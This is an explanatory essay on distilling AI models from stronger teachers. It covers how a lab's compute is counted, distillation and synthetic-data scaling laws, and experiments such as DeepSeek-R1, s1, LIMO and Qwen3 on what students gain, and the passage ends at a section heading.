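# Distillation from stronger AI models and why a lab's own compute predicts less of its capability

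## What distillation is and how a lab's compute is counted

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. AI developers have used it for over a decade, mostly to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. A lab can also distill a model it does not own, in which case the student benefits from computation that another lab paid for.

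Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Labs with more compute generally build better models, yet labs with very different amounts of compute have released models of similar capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's compute, gives a well-known example. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its R1 model with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while OpenAI's o1, which R1 came close to on some benchmarks, may have taken ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its GPT-4o model and that the later stages of training added little compute. But spending shows a similar gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called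 Z.ai), combined.

"Similar" here still includes a lag, and the measured size of that lag depends on who picks the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

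Distillation is only one possible explanation for how a lab with little compute stays that close. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who credit Chinese labs with ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, that need less computation. A lab can also copy methods that a richer lab has shown to work. Distillation differs in that it gives the student's maker the use of a finished model, as well as any ideas about how to build one.

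### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The paper argues that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises pictures gives a probability to every label it knows. For a photograph of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" may be tiny but still many times that of "carrot", and that ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things look alike. The ordinary training label, "BMW", doesn't include this information.

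The difficulty is that the informative probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by adjusting the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score for label i, its probability is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising T flattens the distribution. Take three labels with scores of 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%; at T = 5 they are about 52%, 29% and 19%, and the unlikely labels now count for something. The student trains at the same high temperature to match these "soft targets", then goes back to T = 1 for use.

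On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term, though they tuned that correction on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the result. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large one assigned to images of other digits.

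A language model is the same kind of classifier, with tokens (words or pieces of words) for labels. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples one. Outsiders normally see only the sampled tokens, because most of them use the model through an API, an interface that takes a request from a customer's program and returns text without the full set of probabilities behind it. For that reason the researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, argues that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API. He prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data. LawAI, which studies AI law and policy, also notes that the concept has evolved since students trained on a teacher's probabilities. "Distillation" now covers training on a teacher's text as well.

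Training on sampled text is noisier than training on the teacher's full distribution, but the objective is the same on average. Suppose the teacher gives token i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i. Training on the full distribution minimizes −Σ p_i log q_i. Training on a sampled token minimizes −log q_i for that token, and the average of this loss over many samples is the same sum, provided nobody filters the samples or changes the temperature. A student that has only text can therefore compensate for the noise by training on more of it.

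### Answers, tasks and grades

A teacher model can help at more than one point in training. Its most obvious use is to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further to reproduce those answers. People can write the examples, but a strong model writes them faster and, in many fields, better.

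The answers are more useful for training when they include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. For a hard mathematics problem, a trace lets the student model imitate the steps that led to the answer as well as the answer itself. Providers often hide these traces or show only a summary. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

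The other uses are in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to the better attempts. A teacher can write the large supply of problems this requires. It can also help grade the attempts. Some problems have an answer key or a test that a computer can run, but an essay or a research plan has neither, so a developer may give the teacher a list of criteria and have it score the student's work. A model used this way is called a reward model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all of these uses in an account of campaigns that the company attributes to three Chinese labs.

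Who supplies the computation depends on how the teacher is used. When the teacher writes the answers, it does the hard part and the student only has to learn from them. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which another model's attempts cannot replace. According to Interconnects, generation takes most of the compute, so a lab that borrows tasks and grades from a stronger model still has to supply most of the compute itself.

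### Distillation within one lab

Distillation is common and not improper in itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post that complains of competitors, and adds that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of those labs founded, distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. The training can be identical in both cases, and the difference is whether the teacher's owner agreed to it.

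OpenAI's "mini" models are a familiar product of distillation. Based on how fast they run, Epoch AI thinks it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, although the small models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. A distilled model can also overtake the larger model it learned from, at least until a new version of the larger model comes out. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a while. He attributes much of this lead to good internal distillation from versions of Opus.

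A lab that owns the teacher can also use the older, richer form of distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model family, describes how the company first trained separate experts for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, the experts supply their probabilities for every token it might have chosen at each step, and training moves the student's distribution towards theirs. Because the student trains on its own text, it learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes. An outsider with API access could not do this, since it needs the teachers' full probabilities.

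### Estimating the operations

Labs often do not publish their compute, so outsiders estimate it. The standard arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out, starts from a single token. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about three times as much, because the training software must also pass the error back through the network, and the backward pass costs twice the forward one. With N parameters and D tokens, that gives

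training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

generation compute ≈ 2 × N × D

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate about 33 times too large. The estimate excludes the extra computation for attention over long texts, as well as the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation that came after the main run.

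If R1 is the teacher, it has 37 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. Generating them takes about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute that went into R1. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that text once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real projects use more compute to generate the text, since the teacher also has to read the prompts and developers throw away many of its answers. Chips are also idle more of the time when generating than when training, so the same number of operations takes longer. Even with a hundredfold allowance for all this, generating the text would take less than one per cent of the compute used to train R1.

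When a developer doesn't disclose parameter and token counts, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, typically 30–50% in large training runs. If those details are also missing, Epoch may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. Estimates made this way are no use for studying distillation. If a student model scored well because of its teacher, the method would overestimate the student's compute and hide the gap between its compute and its capability. Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis that relates benchmarks to compute.

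The remaining estimates are rough. Epoch's 90% interval is a factor of three either way for estimates it labels "confident" and about 31 for those it labels "speculative". A tenfold gap between two models could therefore be due to estimation error alone if one of the figures is speculative.

### Whose compute, and which part of it

Forecasters like compute because it is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can quantify, and because it correlates fairly well with results. Within a family of models built the same way at different sizes, benchmark scores rise with compute along a curve that researchers can fit in advance. The correlation is looser across families, but Epoch AI finds that it remains. Compute is also useful to governments because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Several laws therefore attach duties to models trained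 with more than a set number of FLOP. Compute also figures in forecasts about countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US compute advantage over China at nine to one and argues that this speeds up research, because more experiments can run in parallel.

Such comparisons can go wrong even before distillation comes into them, because "a lab's compute" may mean the final training run or everything the lab spends on research. The final run is the one that produces the model with a name. Before it come experiments at smaller scales, the generation of synthetic data, and whole models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two quantities at the three companies where they could find the data:

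| Company | Period of research spending | Research compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of computing operations could differ. The error bars are also wide. A good part of MiniMax's higher figure comes from one family of video models whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess.

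A lab's final training run can shrink while its research compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Ranking the two models by final-run compute would put them in the wrong order.

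Distillation brings in a third quantity, the teacher's compute. For a model like GPT-5-mini, the compute for the final training run leaves out the teacher's, but a total for OpenAI would include it. If another lab owns the teacher, the total for the student's lab will not include that compute. The formula 6 × N × D counts a token from a rival's best model the same as a token from a web page. Epoch's database adds the compute of any pretrained base model that a developer builds on, but its published method does not include a teacher's compute. The student's lab pays to generate the training data, usually through API fees, which may not be recorded as compute. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", including American academics and his own team, who used millions of hours of borrowed and donated chip time to make synthetic data for the open model Olmo 3.

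It is harder to decide how much of the teacher's compute to credit to the student. Counting all of it would make little sense if the student took only some coding skill from a model that thousands of other customers also use. Counting only the compute used to generate the text, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the R1 example, leaves out the training that made the teacher's text useful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) avoid this problem by dividing Chinese models' capabilities by origin. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data, while the US-derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Measuring each part requires knowing how much more a student gains from a teacher than it could have gained by using the same compute on its own.

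## What scaling laws say about learning from a teacher

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers find one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. With one law for ordinary training and another for distillation, they can estimate how much a teacher improves performance at equal compute.

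Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of this kind that they knew of. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on English web text. The teachers learned by predicting the next token. The students then read different text from the same collection and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The researchers varied the student's size and number of training tokens in some runs and the teacher in others, keeping the other model fixed. They derived their formula from 697 runs.

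### The formula

The study measures a model by its loss on text it has not seen, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. For ordinary training, the law is

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are fitted constants. With the published values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of about 2.38. That makes it roughly as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely ones.

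For a student that learns from a teacher, the law becomes

L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S | The student's loss | |
| L_T | The teacher's loss | |
| N_S | The student's parameters, leaving out the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers | |
| D_S | The number of tokens the student distils on | |
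| L̃_S | The loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on D_S tokens | |
| A′, α′ | How the gap to the teacher shrinks as the student gets larger | 2243, 0.321 |
| B′, β′ | How the gap shrinks as the student sees more tokens | 24181, 0.637 |
| γ′ | An exponent on those two terms together | 0.764 |
| c₀ | How fast the gap widens as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| d₁ | The ratio of L_T to L̃_S at which the teacher's influence changes character | 1.315 |
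| c₁, f₁ | How large that change is, and how gradual | 522.6, 0.090 |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket has the same form as the ordinary law, so the gap narrows as the student grows or trains for longer. The two factors before it depend on how strong the teacher is. The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%. Every factor in the gap is positive, which implies that a student can never beat its teacher, but in some of the runs students did.

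The formula does not include the teacher's size or training data. Busbridge and colleagues found that these factors affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss were equally useful even if they differed in size and data. The compute used to train a teacher therefore helps a student only by lowering the teacher's loss.

### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on what goes on the bill. If F(N) is the number of operations needed to run a model of size N on one token (about 2N), the full cost of making one student is

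compute ≈ 3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) D_S + 3 F(N_T) D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher to get its probabilities, and the third is training the teacher.

If the compute used to train the teacher counts towards the total, a lab that wants one good model of a certain size always does better to train it directly than to use the same compute to train a teacher and distil from it. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, because otherwise an indirect way of fitting the text would beat the direct way with the same compute. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if it will have many students or if the lab also wants to sell access to it.

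If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a threshold of compute or tokens that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model of a given size, while distillation does so only with exactly the right teacher. Distillation therefore gets a student to a given loss sooner but doesn't lower the best loss it could eventually reach.

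A lab that distils a rival's model has an advantage because the rival has already trained the teacher, and only training the student normally counts towards the lab's own compute. The threshold still matters, because a lab with plenty of compute and good data has less to gain from a given teacher than a lab that is short of both.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The best teacher often doesn't produce the best student, and researchers call this the capacity gap. As teachers improved in the experiments behind the distillation law, their students improved at first, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse.

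The formula shows how this can happen. When the teacher is much stronger than the student, the complicated middle factor is close to 1, and the law reduces to

L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

where K depends only on the student's size and tokens. A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point, which comes when the gap between student and teacher equals L_T / c₀. With the fitted c₀, that is about 39% of the teacher's loss. By this arithmetic a teacher with a loss of 2.0 is already as strong as is useful for a student that ends up at about 2.8, and a still better teacher would harm it.

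Busbridge and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a much simpler setting, where the true function is a sum of many simple functions. The teacher can represent the first m of these and the student the first n, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. While m is smaller than n, every function the teacher adds also helps the student. Once m is larger, the teacher has to spread its limited total over functions that the student cannot represent, so it shrinks the coefficients on the ones the student can. The student copies the shrunken coefficients and ends up further from the true function.

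The earlier *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher size grows roughly in proportion to the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case, which holds when every teacher has the most efficient balance of size and training data. In their account, the capacity gap is a difference in learning ability, so a small teacher can also be too strong if it has trained for very long.

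*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that only the teacher's loss matters. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, with four sizes and six amounts of data, and used each one to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The teacher's loss predicted how much the student improved at predicting text of the kind it had trained on, whatever the teacher's size, but it didn't predict the student's gain in accuracy on 15 benchmarks. Among the teachers with the most training, the one the same size as the student raised accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training, while one with 8 billion parameters and a much lower loss raised it by only 2.8%. Those differences are small and the benchmark scores are noisy, so the exact ranking may not hold up. Still, a scaling law for loss is an uncertain guide to the capabilities that people compare between labs.

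Lu and Liu also found that weak teachers can help. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters was less than half the student's size and had less training, but it still raised the student's accuracy by 1.3% when the student learned from both the real text and the teacher. So a student's gain doesn't prove that its teacher was stronger.

### From full probabilities to sampled text

The distillation law assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 in the study). API customers normally don't get all these probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to students trained on sampled text, but they did not test this and call for a separate study.

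In side experiments, they kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each step, and the student's loss rose by 0.11. Adding ordinary training on the real text brought the loss within 0.01 of that of a student trained on all the teacher's token probabilities. Training only on the teacher's single most likely token made students overconfident, and more training made this worse, because always taking the top token misrepresents how often the others occur. Random sampling doesn't have that bias, so how an outsider collects a teacher's text can matter as well as how much they collect.

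The closest thing to a scaling law for sampled text comes from Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They studied rewriting, in which a model turns an existing web page into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and another model trains on a mixture of rewritten and original pages. Their law is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

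where R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, E(R) is the loss that remains at that share, and F is a penalty for repeating original text when only T tokens of it are available. They also charged for the rewriting, at two operations per parameter for every token the rewriter reads and the same again for every token it writes.

The best share of rewrites grew with the budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. To test the forecast, the team trained a model with 22 billion parameters at 10²² FLOP, and its loss came within 1.1% of the prediction. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that took about ten times as much compute to train as the new model. The new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, though it was slightly worse on average across all 16. Rewrites explain only part of the wins, since a model of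 the same size trained only on original pages beat the rewriter on six collections.

For mathematics and code, the best mixture contained no original pages. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter's training data, which included collections of mathematics and code that were better than anything in the students' web pages. The students learned some of that material through the rewriter's output. A lab that trains on a rival's outputs may thus gain from the rival's data as well as its compute.

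This law has no term for the quality of the rewriter, so it cannot predict what a student would gain from a much stronger one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that larger students benefit more from synthetic text, but that the benefit eventually stops growing as the generator becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains from adding more text also levelled off, at around 300 billion tokens, for models trained on synthetic text for mathematics.

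The general shape of the distillation law probably carries over to API outputs: an existing teacher saves compute, returns diminish, and a teacher can be too strong. The fitted constants don't carry over, because they come from small models trained on web pages with a teacher's probabilities for every token. A lab with API access usually chooses its own questions, collects the answers, and uses them to fine-tune a model already trained on most of the web.

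### Reasoning models

A law for reasoning also needs a different measure of success, because the loss on web text reveals little about whether a model can solve a problem. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used the share of mathematics problems that a student got right. Their teachers had first improved through reinforcement learning, and the students then learned from them by on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to merge its experts. Across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the student's best accuracy G followed

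1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^0.95

where G_T is the teacher's accuracy, sizes are in billions of parameters, and a teacher larger than the student counts as if it were the student's size.

The last factor means that halving the teacher's errors almost halves the student's. Surprisingly, if two teachers are equally accurate and neither is larger than the student, the student makes about 21% more errors when it learns from one with twice as many parameters as the other. The cap on teacher size reflects another form of the capacity gap. The smallest student reached 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion parameters but only 37.7% with one of 14 billion. Every student larger than its teacher outperformed it. The law still depends on token probabilities, so it applies most directly to a lab that distils its own models or openly available ones.

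*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that neither a teacher's size nor its scores reliably predicted how much students gained from learning from its written reasoning. Models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out that earlier work compared students of different teachers without checking whether any had improved. When they added this check to one well-known set of mathematics experiments, they found that most of the students had got worse. The students were already good at mathematics, and copying another model's solutions may have overwritten some of that ability. On a second set of tasks, where the teachers were at least 30 percentage points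 ahead of the students on average, most students improved. The capacity gap appeared in only some of these tasks, and when one teacher was far better than another, its students were as good or better. Most of that advantage came from the stronger teacher solving more problems, which gave its students more correct solutions to learn from.

Even when a teacher's reasoning traces are free, training a student on them also takes more compute than training it on ordinary answers, because the traces are longer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) put them at 5 to 20 times the length. It found that using the same compute to train a larger model on short answers was usually more efficient, although tasks with open-ended answers consistently benefited from the traces.

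Whether API customers learn less than someone with the teacher's full probabilities depends on how they use the teacher's text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the same student, teacher and problems. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raised the student's average score on four mathematics contests by 1.7 points, while matching the teacher's probabilities raised it by 17.2. A third method, which used only text and made the teacher a reward model, raised it by 30.2 points. The teacher wrote the marking criteria for this method by comparing its own solutions with the student's attempts.

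This seems to be because a teacher's probabilities measure how much an answer resembles what the teacher would have written. On a fixed set of attempts, the teacher tended to give correct answers lower probabilities than wrong ones, while the marks separated right from wrong quite well. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, also found that the kind of text can matter more than access to probabilities. They shrank a model and retrained it to classify financial headlines. Matching the teacher's probabilities on the labels alone further damaged the model's general knowledge, but adding the teacher's reasoning restored some of what it had lost. Both results are for narrow tasks, but they rule out treating API access as a weaker version of full access that follows the same scaling law with a fixed reduction in performance.

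### What the teacher's text costs to generate

In Interconnects, Lambert estimates the size of two reported campaigns against American models, which Anthropic attributes to Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together they involved about 16.4 million exchanges. He assumes each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for his own team's Olmo 3 had 20 billion.

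Assume that the teacher had between 10¹¹ and 10¹² active parameters, and that its training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These are round numbers for a leading model and do not come from Anthropic. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the cost of generating the text, with its share of the training run in brackets, is then:

| Teacher's active parameters | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
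|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²² FLOP (0.006%) | 8 × 10²² FLOP (0.016%) |
| 10¹² | 3 × 10²³ FLOP (0.06%) | 8 × 10²³ FLOP (0.16%) |

If the teacher also read one prompt token for every token it wrote, the figures would double. In programming work a model may process the same long files repeatedly, so the real multiple could be higher, but even ten times the largest figure would be 1.6% of the assumed training run. A smaller training run would raise the percentages in proportion.

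The percentages show how cheap access is compared with building the teacher, but not how much of the teacher's capability the student acquired. Suppose the teacher's owner had trained a model of the same size on ten times as much data. Training would have cost ten times as much, while each token of output would cost the same, so the percentage would fall to a tenth of its value. Yet the teacher would be better, and its answers would probably be more useful to the student.

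The benefit also depends on what the student could already do and on how its developers use the text. Lambert calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and notes that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, the method based on marking needed about 1,600 training examples to equal the best score that matching probabilities reached on one contest with 15,400.

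The rewriting experiment shows that the compute a teacher uses to produce training data is only loosely related to how much the student benefits. The rewrites for the largest run took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the formula that Roberts and colleagues use, or roughly 0.15% of the compute used to train the rewriter. That is close to the highest figure in the table. On average, those rewrites closed almost 90% of the gap in text prediction between a model trained only on the original pages and the rewriter, though they closed only about 70% of it for programming languages. They made no useful difference on one large collection of ordinary English web text.

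## Experiments on what students gain from a stronger model

Measuring what a teacher contributes requires two copies of the same base model, one that learns from the teacher and one that gets comparable training without it. Many studies test only the distilled copy, so its score combines what the teacher added with what the student could already do. The studies with a proper comparison mostly use small open models and mathematics problems. Their results have changed a great deal since 2023, when students appeared to learn little more than their teachers' style.

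### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Much of this text came from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Automatic tests showed almost none of this improvement. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% correctly before the training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT answered 31%. The student had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and neat layout but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but starting from a larger base model did.

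A narrower experiment in the same paper went much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on those raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. So even in 2023, a student could gain a specific skill from a few thousand well-chosen examples. The attempt to pick up general ability failed because it relied on miscellaneous chat, which contained final answers and very little of the reasoning behind them.

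### Learning to reason from written solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, gave much stronger results. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The other had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had put together with R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems.

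The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is an American mathematics contest, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier math problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming puzzles.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
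| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy beat the reinforcement-learning copy on every benchmark. On AIME, it closed 78% of the gap between that copy and R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. On the science questions, it closed 43%. DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal compute, but reinforcement learning almost certainly used much more, because the model had to generate many attempts at every training step.

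That comparison depends on how good DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was in January 2025. Two months later, ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) reported 50% on AIME from the same base model with half as many steps, which beat DeepSeek's result but was still far behind the distilled copy. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, also built on Qwen2.5-32B, reached 79.5% that same month, mostly through reinforcement learning. Alibaba started from a version that had already had some fine-tuning, so QwQ-32B isn't a pure test of learning without examples, but it does show that a model of that size could score above 72.6%.

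A student can get a good part of the benefit from very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were difficult and covered many subjects. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking supplied the reasoning traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the software added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop early, which made it keep working. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this second gain is two more correct answers.

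The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random thousand from the same pool gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took about 56 times as many chip-hours as training on the selected thousand. Still, the s1 student, trained on 1,000 examples, scored well below the 72.6% that DeepSeek's student reached with 800,000.

A thousand solutions probably didn't teach the model that much mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same kind of Qwen model on 17,000 long traces and on versions damaged in various ways. Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2%, while deleting or shuffling steps lowered it much more. The students seem to have learned how to lay out a long attempt, with checks and fresh starts, and to have applied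 this to mathematics they had already learned.

If that is right, a student model originally trained on less mathematics should gain much less. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LIMO* by training two generations of Qwen models, each with 32 billion parameters, on the same 817 worked solutions. The newer model reached 57% on AIME and the older one about 10%. Alibaba had originally trained the newer model on far more mathematical text, so most of the compute that made the 817 examples effective was spent on the student's original training.

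### The saving in chip time

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from the written answers of larger Qwen models, then trained one copy with each method.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
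| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.0 | |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The distilled copy improved more than the one trained with reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the chip time, probably because it got more feedback. In reinforcement learning, a student may write 10,000 tokens and then get a single mark, right or wrong, for all of them. A student with a teacher gets a correction at every token, so it needs far fewer attempts.

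The GPU hours don't include building the teacher. A lab without a strong model of its own can use this method with an open model, but not through a rival's API. A strong open teacher can therefore be more useful than a slightly better closed one.

The Qwen team also measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged on both contests, at 90.0% and 83.3%, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Each rise is only one problem out of 30, which is weak evidence on its own, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their models did better after reinforcement learning when given one try, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds. Distilled models solved problems that their base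 models never solved.

On this account, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could occasionally do already, while a teacher can add something new. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim about reinforcement learning. After a much longer run of it, their model solved some problems that it had failed on every earlier try. However, their starting model had been distilled from R1.

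### Full traces against summaries

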